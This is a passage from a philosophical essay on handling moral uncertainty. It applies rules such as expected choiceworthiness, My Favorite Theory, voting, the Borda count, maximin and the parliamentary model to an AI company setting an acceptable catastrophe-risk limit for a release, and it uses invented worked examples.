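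Even closely related theories can lack a fixed exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a version of prioritarianism on which a life is worth the square root of its length in years. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are worth 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under this prioritarianism. Nine more years for a 64-year-old are still worth 9 under utilitarianism, but only about 0.54 under prioritarianism. No single exchange rate makes the two theories' values match for both people.

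Another method is to consult intuitions about particular cases. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. MacAskill and colleagues ask how wrong it would be to keep the money if Singer is right, compared with how wrong it would be to give it away if he is mistaken. They put the cost of saving a life through charity at about $3,200. It seems clearly wrong to refuse to spend that much on a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, so they infer that the first wrong is at least ten times as serious as the second. They find the intuition much less certain when the chance is one in a hundred. On these figures, someone with a 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with less than 1% perhaps need not. The method gives a usable answer but leaves a tenfold range of uncertainty, and a drowning child is much easier to imagine than the loss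 of every future generation.

A company that is unsure about the scale also cannot simply average over the possibilities, because the result depends on which view's unit it holds fixed. Suppose it thinks the stakes are equally likely to be the same on every view or 1,000 times larger on the future-generations view. If it holds the unit of the existing-people view fixed, the average stakes on the future-generations view are about 500, and the limit is 0.23%. If it holds the unit of the future-generations view fixed, the stakes on the other two views are either 1 or 0.001, which averages about a half, and the limit is 15%. This is a version of the two-envelope paradox, in which an unopened envelope seems worth more or less depending on which envelope's contents are used as the unit.

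MacAskill and colleagues believe that some comparisons are nevertheless true, because choiceworthiness comes in absolute amounts, as mass does. Just as every object could have twice the mass in a world otherwise like ours, two moral theories could rank every option in the same order while everything matters twice as much on one of them. If so, there is a fact about which unit to use. But each familiar theory then has infinitely many versions with different stakes, and the company has to decide how much to believe each one. The only guidance is to weigh intuitions against theoretical arguments, as is usual in ethics.

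### Giving theories "equal say"

If no fact settles how two theories compare, one response is to prevent either from having more influence than its credence warrants. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. Applying this to the three possible outcomes of the release decision (a success, no release and a catastrophe) makes the stakes equal on all three views and sets the risk limit at 20%.

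MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's rule gives too much power to theories that sort almost everything into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act forces ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in a view that forbids lying absolutely. If she could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door, Lockhart's rule would require her to treat the lie as being as bad on the absolutist view as those lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

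They recommend giving theories the same variance, a standard measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A theory that puts half of all acts at the top of its scale and half at the bottom has a large variance for its range, so this method reduces its influence. They offer two reasons for thinking that equal variance is the right way to give theories what they call "equal say":

- A theory that gives every option the same score has no effect on a decision, so it makes sense to measure influence by how far a theory's scores are from being uniform. This distance is always the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.
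- Before anyone knows how credence will be divided, a tiny increase in the credence in any theory should improve the decision by the same amount on that theory's own scale. Only equal variance has this result.

The method still needs a list of outcomes or options to score. With equal weight on a success, no release and a catastrophe, the limit on acceptable risk in the running example is 22%. But MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalize variance over the options actually available. If the only options are to release or not, the gap between them is then the same size on every theory, whatever the risk, so the option favored by views with more total credence wins. At a risk of 1%, views with a total credence of 0.6 oppose the release. Below 0.1%, views with a total credence of at least 0.7 favor it, and below one in a million all of them do. The limit is therefore 0.1%.

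Adding a third option, such as a six-month delay, would change the spread of scores and might change the answer. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks highest. They tentatively accept this because nobody could work out a theory's variance over every conceivable option.

Equal variance is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. They imagine a man who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests do, then that his own happiness does. Less seems to matter on each new view he holds. Under equal variance, the total at stake would stay the same until he believed that nothing mattered, and then drop to zero. They therefore use real comparisons between theories where these exist and equal variance where they don't.

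In the running example, this could mean that the existing-people and future-generations views agree on the gain, while the rights view has the same variance as the other two combined. If the company gives the three outcomes equal weight, the limit is 0.13%. The table lists the results, which all use the same invented credences and break-even risks.

| How the company compares stakes | Stakes on the existing-people, future-generations and rights views | Combined limit |
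|---|---|---|
| All views agree on how bad the catastrophe is | 2, 1, 1 | 29% |
| Equal variance over the three outcomes | 1.15, 1, 1 | 22% |
| Equal range over the three outcomes | 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Future-generations stakes multiplied by 1,000 | 1, 1,000, 1 | 0.17% |
| Two views agree on the gain, equal variance for the rights view | 2, 1,000, 790 | 0.13% |
| Equal variance over the two options | No fixed ratio | 0.1% |
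| All views agree on the gain | 2, 1,000, 1,000,000 | One in 300,000 |

### If no comparison exists

Some philosophers think theories are never comparable, and John Broome thinks they almost never are. One of their arguments is that a theory only has to put options and gambles in order. The order determines which differences within the theory are larger, but the unit for measuring them is arbitrary, as it is for temperature, so nothing makes a unit of one theory equal to a unit of another.

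Another argument is that natural comparisons between theories have absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues report Brian Hedden's example of someone who could increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but would halve average happiness by doing so. On the total view this is an improvement, but on the average view, which values only average wellbeing, it is a loss. If a unit of wellbeing has the same value on both views, the person should go ahead unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

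MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. It makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, and this compares the stakes on her old view with those on her new one. The reply is convincing against the claim that comparisons are never possible. It helps less with the rights view, because people share no such judgment about how its stakes compare with those of the other two views.

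Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, mention a more permissive position, on which everyone must choose a way of comparing theories but many choices are rationally acceptable, just as some philosophers think many different starting credences are. A company could then reasonably choose almost any row of the table, and two companies with the same moral and factual beliefs could set limits that differ by a factor of thousands.

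If the sceptics are right, the company learns very little from the rule. An average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so the limit would be between one in a million and 50%, which the company already knew. Methods that work without a common scale are then more attractive. Van de Poel is among those who object to relying on expected choiceworthiness to decide how much risk is acceptable.

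### When the future is large

Greaves and Ord apply the rule to someone who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. Alongside the total view, they consider the average view, person-affecting views, and views on which each extra life adds less value than the one before. In one of their cases, an action slightly benefits everyone now alive but creates a small risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the action's expected loss on the total view grows without limit, while its gain on every rival view that favours it stays below a fixed amount. If that population is large enough, the total view therefore determines what the rule recommends, however small the credence in it.

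Their figures suggest the future doesn't have to be very large for the total view to outweigh the person-affecting view. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born each century, each living a hundred years. Suppose also that people now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the expected gain is a tenth of a generation's wellbeing and the loss is a thousandth, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. If present people's wellbeing has the same value on both views, they should make the sacrifice as long as their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

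The same figures give a limit on the acceptable risk from a release that would raise everyone's lifetime wellbeing by 0.1%. On the total view alone, the break-even risk is about one in ten million. A company with 1% credence in the total view and the rest in a person-affecting view could accept a risk of about one in 100,000. Counting the deaths of people now alive would barely change this.

Greaves and Ord show that dividing credence among several critical-level views has the same effect as holding one view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. (The total view counts as having a critical level of zero.) In the earlier example, future people had an average wellbeing of 10, so a critical level of 11 gave the future negative value. But someone who divides their credence equally between that view and the total view should act as if the critical level were 5.5, and try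 hard to prevent extinction. If the average critical level were above 10, avoiding a large future population would instead override everything else.

This assumes that the total and person-affecting views assign the same value to helping people alive now. If the company gives the views "equal say" instead, it is much harder for the total view to prevail, and Greaves and Ord reach no general conclusion. They also leave out rights, and theories on which some outcomes can't be ranked.

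Greaves and Ord agree that people sometimes shouldn't let a view they think is 99% likely to be false determine what they do. For example, nobody should act on a minuscule credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire. But people insure their houses even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%, and Greaves and Ord think extinction risk is more like the insurance case than the cat case. They doubt that an honest inquirer could have a credence below about 1% in the total view and its critical-level relatives combined, because serious philosophers defend the total view and every rival to it also has unpleasant implications.

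This defence works well for the extinction case, where the calculation needs a credence of around 1%. It is weaker for their example of settling other planets, where a credence of one in 100 million is enough. They don't claim to have refuted readers who see such results as a reason to give up the rule.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with a tiny credence determines a decision because of its enormous stakes. Suppose the company in the running example starts with equal stakes and a limit of 20%. It then considers a fourth view, to which it gives a credence of one in a million. On this view, a release has no value and a catastrophe is a trillion times as bad as on the others. The limit falls to about one in five million.

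Now suppose the fourth view is that creating a superintelligent successor is worth a trillion times as much as anything on the other views, whether or not humans survive. If the release would create such a successor, the rule favours the release even when a catastrophe is certain, so there is no limit on the acceptable risk. Anyone can think up both views, and for a company that takes both seriously, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on the ratio between its tiny credences in them.

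Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a view that forbids lying absolutely. If the absolutist view makes lying infinitely wrong, the rule requires him to let the ten people die. But he should also have a tiny credence in a view that makes letting them die infinitely wrong. Both options then have an infinitely bad component, so the rule can't rank them.

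Doug can't reasonably avoid the problem by setting his credence in absolutism to zero, because then nothing could ever change his mind about it. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Someone with a tiny credence that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife faces it too, and whatever solves the problem there should also solve it for moral theories. They think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution. The usual one is to cap how good or bad anything can be, but then decisions depend oddly on how much value already exists, and anyone close to the cap gets bizarre advice. Their reply supports the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty, but a company can't use it to decide what to do.

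Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define fanaticism mathematically and change the rule to avoid it. They imagine a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. There is a 50% chance that four people are in the left room, while one person is certainly in the right room. The robot's designers give it a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory of strict duties that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted average is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory with a credence of 0.99 favors the left.

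They prove that this can always happen. Whatever theories and options someone begins with, it is possible to add further theories, with a total credence as small as anyone likes, that determine the final ranking. They propose two replacements for the ordinary average:

- The trimmed average leaves out the theories with the lowest scores for an option, up to a chosen total credence, and the theories with the highest scores, up to the same total.
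- The median ranks each option by its middle score, with half the credence in theories that score it higher and half in theories that score it lower.

The median removes fanaticism completely. In the running example it gives a limit of 0.1%, whatever the stakes, because above that risk, views that together have more than half the credence give the release a negative score. But the median also allows the recklessness that expected choiceworthiness was meant to prevent, because a theory with a credence of 0.51 would decide every question by itself, even one that is trivial on that theory and a matter of life and death on all the others.

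Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise. In the running example, where the stakes on the future-generations view are 1,000 times those on the others, trimming up to 29% of credence from each end removes nothing and leaves the limit at 0.17%. Trimming up to 30% removes the whole future-generations view at any risk much above 0.1%, and the limit rises to 29%.

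The result also depends on how finely the company divides its theories. If it split the future-generations view into thirty slightly different versions with a credence of 0.01 each, trimming up to 29% would remove all but one of them, and the limit would be 2%. Trimming is a reasonable protection against views with a credence of one in a million, but it is a bad way to treat a view the company takes seriously. Someone has to decide where the line between the two lies. Another response to fanaticism replaces the average with bargaining between imagined delegates for each theory.

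### Putting a number on a prohibition

The rights view in the running example has a finite score, since a break-even risk of one in a million means the loss is 999,999 times the gain. Many people who believe in rights would say that no such ratio exists. To represent a strict prohibition faithfully, a company could make the loss infinite, but the combined limit would then be zero if the company had any credence at all in the rights view, or undefined if another view made cancelling the release infinitely wrong.

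MacAskill and colleagues suggest one way to avoid infinite values. A company could treat a prohibition as only a ranking, on which killing is always worse than not killing but there is no fact about how much worse. The company would then need a method that works with rankings.

The other way is to keep the infinite ratio but question how the absolutist's scale of value compares with the utilitarian's. On Doug's absolutist view, not lying is infinitely more important than saving a life. This could mean that a life matters as much as utilitarians think and a lie matters infinitely more than they think, or that a lie matters as much as they think and a life matters almost nothing. MacAskill and colleagues find the first reading more natural. But if Doug gives the second reading even about a hundredth as much credence as he gives absolutism, he should lie under the rule. That is the intuitive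 result, but it comes from weighing one small credence with enormous stakes against another.

The remaining option is to accept a finite score. Szabo and colleagues do this for the robot's duties, following threshold deontology, which holds that duties are very strong but enough good can outweigh them. Someone who believes in an absolute prohibition could fairly reply that threshold deontology is a different theory from their own.

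The size of the score also largely determines the limit. With the stakes at 1,000 on the future-generations view and 1 on the rights view, the limit was 0.17%. Raising the stakes on the rights view to 1,000 halves the limit to about 0.08%, and raising them to a million reduces it to about 2.7 in a million.

A company can include a view that requires consent by listing release with and without public approval as separate options and scoring them differently, but this doesn't work for a view that rejects averaging. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively use probability-weighted averages for uncertainty about facts, even for moral theories that handle risk differently. A company that follows them has to treat someone who refuses to risk other people's lives as someone who would accept a small enough risk.

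## Combining the theories without a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness gave the company in the running example limits between one in 300,000 and 29%, depending on how it compared the stakes on its three views. If it has no good way to compare them, it can look for a rule that doesn't need the comparison. But some philosophers reject all rules for handling moral uncertainty, because they think such uncertainty should make no difference to what anyone does.

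### The case for ignoring moral uncertainty

Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) describes Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob then hears speeches against women driving and develops a 10% credence that teaching Sue would be deeply wrong. If the wrong would be serious enough, anyone who weighs wrongs by credence has to say that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob clearly should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent him for refusing, even if she knew he was only being morally cautious.

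Harman's general argument is that what people ought to do usually depends on the true moral theory and on their beliefs about the facts, but not on which moral theory they believe. If people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to do what it requires, and nobody can blame them for it. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Even if Max has thought about morality as much as most people do and listened to the arguments against his view, Harman holds that he is to blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people. A woman who poisons her husband in the belief that she is giving him medicine is different, because she doesn't know what she is doing.

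If so, a company's moral credences can't make a release acceptable. If the future-generations view is true, a company that knowingly takes a 1% risk acts wrongly, no matter how sure it is that only people now alive count.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering people's motives. Carla is baking a cake and isn't certain whether a bottle contains sweetener or arsenic, so it would be wrong for her to use it. Suppose Martha is almost certain that eating meat is permissible, and she is right. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering steak, although tofu would be morally safer. Her only reason to order the tofu would be a wish to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this motive a fetish, since good people care about things like honesty and the welfare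 of their friends.

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, tentatively suggests that no important sense of "ought" depends on uncertainty about basic moral facts. He considers expected value the only serious candidate for a formal rule, and thinks its failure casts doubt on the whole project. According to van de Poel, Hedden also argues that moral facts are in principle accessible to us, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

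Van de Poel replies that moral facts may be inaccessible in practice, even to people who try seriously to find them. He asks what someone should do after doing everything possible to reduce their moral uncertainty. Harman's view doesn't answer this for a company that can't tell which theory is true.

Weatherson responds that rules for moral uncertainty run into the same trouble. Someone could be torn between choosing the option most likely to be permissible and choosing the one with the highest expected moral value. They would need another rule to decide between these, and could be unsure about that rule too. At some point the standard has to come from outside the person's own beliefs. This is a good answer to anyone who wants guidance that depends only on a person's own beliefs. But a rule can still be useful to people who accept it, even if others doubt it.

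*How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, a reply to Harman, argues that the rule can avoid results like Bob's if it uses epistemic probabilities, those that a person's evidence supports. A few speeches are very poor evidence that teaching a woman to drive is deeply wrong, so Bob's 10% is far too high. The credences in the running example would pass this test more easily, because serious philosophers defend all three kinds of view.

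The charge of fetishism is also weaker for AI than for Martha's dinner. People who give some credence to the future-generations view often care about future people, not just about acting rightly. Weatherson allows people to be moved by the risk that an act is cowardly or free-rides on others, and worry about gambling with other people's lives seems to be the same kind of motive.

Weatherson also doesn't apply the argument to public policy, where there is rarely a morally safe option, and he treats decisions by heads of organizations as special. In a case he takes from the philosopher D. Moller, four of a medical school's ten ethics advisers think a research plan would be a moral catastrophe. The dean, Frank, adopts it anyway because the alternative involves slightly more paperwork. Weatherson agrees that Frank acts badly, partly because a dean has a duty to reflect the school's policies and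 viewpoints as well as his own. The head of an AI company is in a position much more like Frank's than Martha's.

### My Favorite Theory

The simplest rule for someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously is to follow the theory they have the most credence in. In the running example, this is the existing-people view, with a credence of 0.4, so the company could accept a risk of up to 50% even though it thinks this view is probably false.

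My Favorite Theory is the rule that you should act on the moral theory you find most credible. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014 against the complaint that it ignores what is at stake on other theories. They replied that the complaint depends on comparing stakes across theories, which they doubted we can do. Van de Poel shares some of their doubts, but points out that it takes only a modest comparison to see that an act that is terrible on one theory is worse than an act that is slightly nasty on another.

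The rule's result also depends on how the company counts theories. Suppose the company notices that the existing-people view comes in two versions, one of which gives less weight to distant years, and that the rights view also comes in two versions. If it splits its credence in each view equally between the two versions, each existing-people version gets 0.2 and each rights version gets 0.15. The future-generations view, still at 0.3, becomes the favorite, and the limit falls from 50% to 0.1%. If the company had split the existing-people and future-generations views instead, the rights view would have been the favorite, with a limit of one in a million.

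Gustafsson and Torpman count two versions of a view as the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This makes matters worse for anyone setting a risk limit. A version with a break-even risk of 49% and another with 51% disagree about a release with a risk of 50%, so they are different theories. Any view that is vague about how to weigh gains against losses therefore divides into many theories, each with a small credence. A simple view, such as that nobody may ever run any risk of killing everyone, remains a single theory and might have the highest credence with only 0.05.

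Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that such a bias may be justified, because needing an arbitrary number makes a theory worse. This is hard to accept here, since every theory that permits some but not all risk needs a limit on how much is permitted.

### Voting on the limit

A related rule, My Favorite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be right. At any risk above 0.1%, views that together have more than half the credence oppose the release, so the limit is 0.1%, as it was under equal variance over the two options. But if the company asked which exact limit is most likely to be right, the answer would be 50%, because no other limit has a credence as high as 0.4.

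The company could also hold an imaginary vote, giving each view votes in proportion to its credence. It would find the winner by listing the limits from strictest to loosest and adding up the credences until the total passes one half. The rights view brings the total to 0.3 and the future-generations view to 0.6, so the future-generations view's limit of 0.1% wins. This limit is the weighted median, and it matches the one from Szabo and colleagues' median rule. It would beat any lower limit by at least 0.7 to 0.3 and any higher limit by at least 0.6 to 0.4.

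Unlike My Favorite Theory, the vote gives the same result if the company splits a view into versions with the same limit. Like the median rule, it prevents fanaticism, but any view with more than half the credence determines the limit by itself. If the company raised its credence in the existing-people view from 0.4 to 0.51, the limit would jump from 0.1% to 50%. Under expected choiceworthiness with equal stakes, the same change would raise the limit only from about 20% to about 26%.

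A vote on limits always has a winner, apart from ties, because the limits lie on a line and, under each view, a limit ranks lower the further it is from that view's preferred limit on either side. A vote on other kinds of options may have no winner. Suppose the company can release the system to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or cancel it, and its three views give the following invented rankings.

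| View | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing-people view | 0.4 | General release | Restricted release | Cancel |
| Future-generations view | 0.3 | Restricted release | Cancel | General release |
| Rights view | 0.3 | Cancel | General release | Restricted release |

The rights view ranks restricted release last because it would benefit only a few customers and still endanger everyone. Views with a total credence of 0.7 rank general release above restricted release, views with 0.7 rank restricted release above canceling, and views with 0.6 rank canceling above general release. Whichever option the company chooses, views with a majority of the credence rank another option higher. Van de Poel gives such cycles as one reason My Favorite Option can fail to produce an answer.

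### The Borda count

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count for theories that only rank options. Each theory gives one point to the option it ranks lowest, two to the next and so on. The company multiplies each theory's points by its credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option. In the case above, general release gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.1 points, restricted release gets 2.0 and canceling gets 1.9, so under the Borda count the company should release the system to everyone.

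Now suppose someone adds a second restricted release, identical to the first except for some pointless paperwork, so that every view ranks it just below the first. With four options, general release gets 2.8 points and the original restricted release gets 3.0. The new option has changed the decision although nobody would choose it, so anyone who can add options can influence the result. With only two options, to release or not, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote and gives a limit of 0.1%.

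Gustafsson no longer accepts My Favorite Theory, and his reason also counts against My Favorite Option and the Borda count. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, but you don't know which. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. Under all three rules, you should choose the bold option whichever theory the paper supports.

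But if the first theory is true, the paper has only a 60% chance of supporting it. On that theory, the policy of always being bold is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. It is also worth 3.4 on the second theory, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on both. The bold policy is therefore worse than the safe one according to every theory you take seriously, even if the theories have no common scale.

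The choice you face depends on which theory the paper supports, which is a little odd. Gustafsson gives a more complicated case without this feature and gets the same result. He also shows that the argument applies to the equal-range and equal-variance methods when they set the scale using only the available options. Expected value avoids the problem as long as people keep the same exchange rate between theories, so he thinks it might still be the best approach even if the rate is arbitrary. A company that takes this advice should use the same scale for every release.

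### Maximin

Under maximin, the company finds each option's lowest score on any theory, then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. If not releasing counts as zero on every view, the highest risk the company may accept is one in a million, because any riskier release has a negative score on the rights view.

Maximin follows the strictest view even if the company gives that view almost no credence. It also needs more of a common scale than it seems to, because it compares worst scores across theories. Suppose the stakes are the same on every view, but a successful release counts as zero instead. Canceling's worst score is then a loss of half the stakes, on the existing-people view. Releasing loses a fraction p of the stakes on every view, so it is better if p is below 50%. Moving the zero has therefore raised the limit from one in a million to 50%.

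### Several rules, one lockdown

Van de Poel applies the rules to his lockdown example, in which a government must choose between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full one. For simplicity, he supposes that the government knows the effects of each option and is uncertain only about morality. It has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice that gives special weight to protecting the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory under which it should minimize infringements of freedom. The scores are hypothetical.

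| Option | Utilitarian | Social justice | Libertarian | Expected choiceworthiness | Borda score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 2.0 | 0 |

Expected choiceworthiness picks a full lockdown, the Borda count picks a partial lockdown, and maximin picks no lockdown. My Favorite Theory also picks a full lockdown, because the social justice theory has the most credence and ranks it first. In votes between pairs of options, a partial lockdown beats no lockdown by 0.8 to 0.2 and ties with a full lockdown. It is the only option that wins a vote and never loses one.

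My Favorite Option can also mean choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Under van de Poel's assumptions about what each theory permits, no lockdown and a full lockdown tie, each with a 0.5 probability of being permissible. This version suits theories made up of duties, but utilitarianism ranks options from better to worse, so it is harder to say which ones it permits.

Van de Poel has two objections to expected choiceworthiness. One is that the government has no basis for choosing the numbers in the table. If the libertarian score for no lockdown were 90 instead of 60, that option would have an expected choiceworthiness of 32 and would win. Van de Poel points out that even if choiceworthiness comes in absolute amounts, we don't know where each theory's options belong on that scale. He thinks the Borda count has the same problem because it adds up points from different theories.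 This is less convincing, since we can treat Borda points as votes, and an election doesn't require every voter to care equally about the outcome.

His other objection, which he believes is new, is that the rule leaves decision-makers unable to justify what they do. We can require people deciding under uncertainty to state the moral reasons behind their decision and to say why they think those reasons favor it on balance, even though we can't require the decision to be objectively right. Van de Poel calls this weak justifiability. A government that ordered a lockdown to protect vulnerable people, or refused one to protect people's freedom, would meet the requirement, but one that could only say that a full lockdown scored 31 would not. He thinks the reasons disappear because the rule mixes them with credences in theories.

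He considers the reply that a good procedure can justify a decision, as it does in a democracy. He answers that expected choiceworthiness has no democratic legitimacy, because it starts from one decision-maker's credences. Another reply is that making the right decision matters more than making a justifiable one. He answers that it isn't clear the rule makes right decisions more likely.

The objection is right about bare numbers, but a company can usually say more. It could explain that it turned down a release because, although the release would probably have helped people now alive, there was a serious chance that it would have wronged every later generation. That is a moral reason, and anyone who buys insurance can understand it. But the company can't explain in this way why its limit is 0.17% and not 0.3%.

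### Deliberation instead of a formula

Van de Poel thinks nearly all the other rules share two mistaken assumptions, and he doesn't conclude that any of them is better. The first assumption is that each theory should rank the options by itself, with moral uncertainty considered only at the end. The second is that exactly one theory is right, so that credences in theories can represent all moral uncertainty.

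He gives several examples of what credences leave out. People may be unsure how to apply a theory, though he admits that a defender of the formulas could count each interpretation as a separate theory. They may also be unsure how to frame the decision. A company might wonder whether a release imposes a risk on the public or merely fails to remove one, and the answer affects which theories are relevant, not just which are true. Moral uncertainty can also create new reasons for action, such as reasons to investigate further, take extra precautions, or look for an option that can be changed later. It may also call for new moral principles, since duty-based theories may not use probabilities to handle uncertainty at all.

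On his alternative, moral theories can complement each other. Different theories draw attention to consent, benefits and fairness, all of which may matter to the same decision. The decision-maker deliberates about them from the start and tries to reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. This needs no numerical exchange rate between theories, and it produces reasons that the decision-maker can state.

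Hypothetical retrospection, which van de Poel takes from Hansson, is one way to combine the theories without a common scale. The decision-maker imagines how each option might turn out and asks whether that result would be acceptable if it happened. Hansson's version relies on present moral values. Van de Poel would judge each result by several moral theories and try to avoid any result that is unacceptable under even one credible theory.

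An AI release is a hard case for this method. A catastrophe would be unacceptable on nearly any credible theory. But if the company cancels the release, people may die of diseases the system would have helped cure, which could be unacceptable on the existing-people view. Van de Poel expects that sometimes no scenario will be acceptable. The decision-maker may then conclude that the risk should not be taken or, if a decision can't be avoided, look for the least unacceptable scenario. He accepts that decision theory might help at this stage. Nearly all of the difficulty with a release that has a small chance of catastrophe arises here, because the company has to decide how small the chance must be for releasing the system to be less unacceptable than canceling.

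Deliberation can still produce a numerical limit. A company's directors might agree that a 1% risk of killing everyone would be outrageous whatever the medical benefits, and that a limit of one in a billion would block systems almost everybody would want. They might then settle on one in 100,000. As with a speed limit, they would have reasons for the rough size of the limit but not for the exact figure.

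The directors would find it harder to keep to the number, because they can reopen their judgments whenever someone raises a new consideration, and they will hear many once a system is finished and customers are waiting. Van de Poel also counts the ability to adjust a decision later as an advantage. The directors could keep some of that flexibility by applying a revised limit only to systems the company has not begun to train.

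Van de Poel's approach does little to restrain self-serving reasoning, because weak justifiability depends on what the decision-maker believes. Harman's Max would meet this standard, since he can state his moral reasons for killing people and explain why he thinks they are good ones. Requiring that his judgments also fit together doesn't help much, because they may already do so. A company whose judgments conflict can make them fit by giving up whichever one would block a release.

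Companies can manipulate the formal rules too, by adjusting credences, splitting theories or adding options. But if a company publishes its inputs, outsiders can change one and see how the limit changes. They would soon notice if the company had raised its credence in the existing-people view from 0.4 to 0.51 just before a release. To check a deliberation, outsiders have to judge the company's reasons, which takes longer and leaves more room for dispute. It may also expose a bad argument that they couldn't see from a credence of 0.51 alone.

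A company is less likely to talk itself into a convenient conclusion if the people it would put at risk take part in the discussion. Van de Poel admits he has not worked out a complete alternative, and he doesn't say who should take part. He criticizes expected choiceworthiness for assuming a single decision-maker, but a single decision-maker could also use van de Poel's method.

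## Combining the theories by parliament and bargaining

The rules so far take a fixed list of options and turn each theory's judgment of them into scores or votes. People who disagree about morality often negotiate instead, and may settle on something that was nobody's first choice. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom proposed that a person who is unsure about morality could imagine a similar negotiation between moral theories.

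In the parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom was developing with Toby Ord, each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain over many issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on the few they care about most, so this person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom offered the model as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and left many of its rules unspecified.

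### A lottery that never happens

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists in this example would have no reason to give the utilitarians anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use the term "proportional chances voting" for the lottery that delegates falsely believe will decide the outcome, and explain why this belief helps. A delegate who expects a lottery wants as few votes as possible to go to options she would hate, and she can draw votes away from them by offering their supporters something better. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority. A real lottery would sometimes pick an option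 that almost everyone had voted against, so the parliament secretly chooses the option with the most votes. Real politicians would eventually discover the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

Suppose the company in the running example has three options. The table gives each option's value according to each view, on that view's own scale. As before, the numbers are invented.

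| View | Credence | Release now | Release after a delay, with safety targets and public approval | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing-people view | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Future-generations view | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Rights view | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

If the three views have 40, 30 and 30 delegates and all delegates vote for their favorite option, immediate release wins with 40 votes, although it is the worst option for the other 60. But delegates who believe a lottery will decide the outcome expect these votes to give a 40% chance of immediate release, a 30% chance of the delayed release and a 30% chance of no release. For the existing-people delegates, that is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. For each of the other two groups, it is worth 0.51. All three groups do better by agreeing to vote for the delayed release, which is worth 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to them respectively.

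The existing-people delegates would accept this deal even if they had a narrow majority. If their view had a credence of 0.51 and the other two views split the rest equally, the lottery would be worth about 0.71 to them, less than the 0.8 they get from the deal. They would do better by holding out only if their credence exceeded two-thirds. In the vote on limits, by contrast, a narrow majority was enough to decide the outcome.

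### Bargaining by formula

Two people could imagine the same negotiation and reach different results. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the imagined negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in economics.

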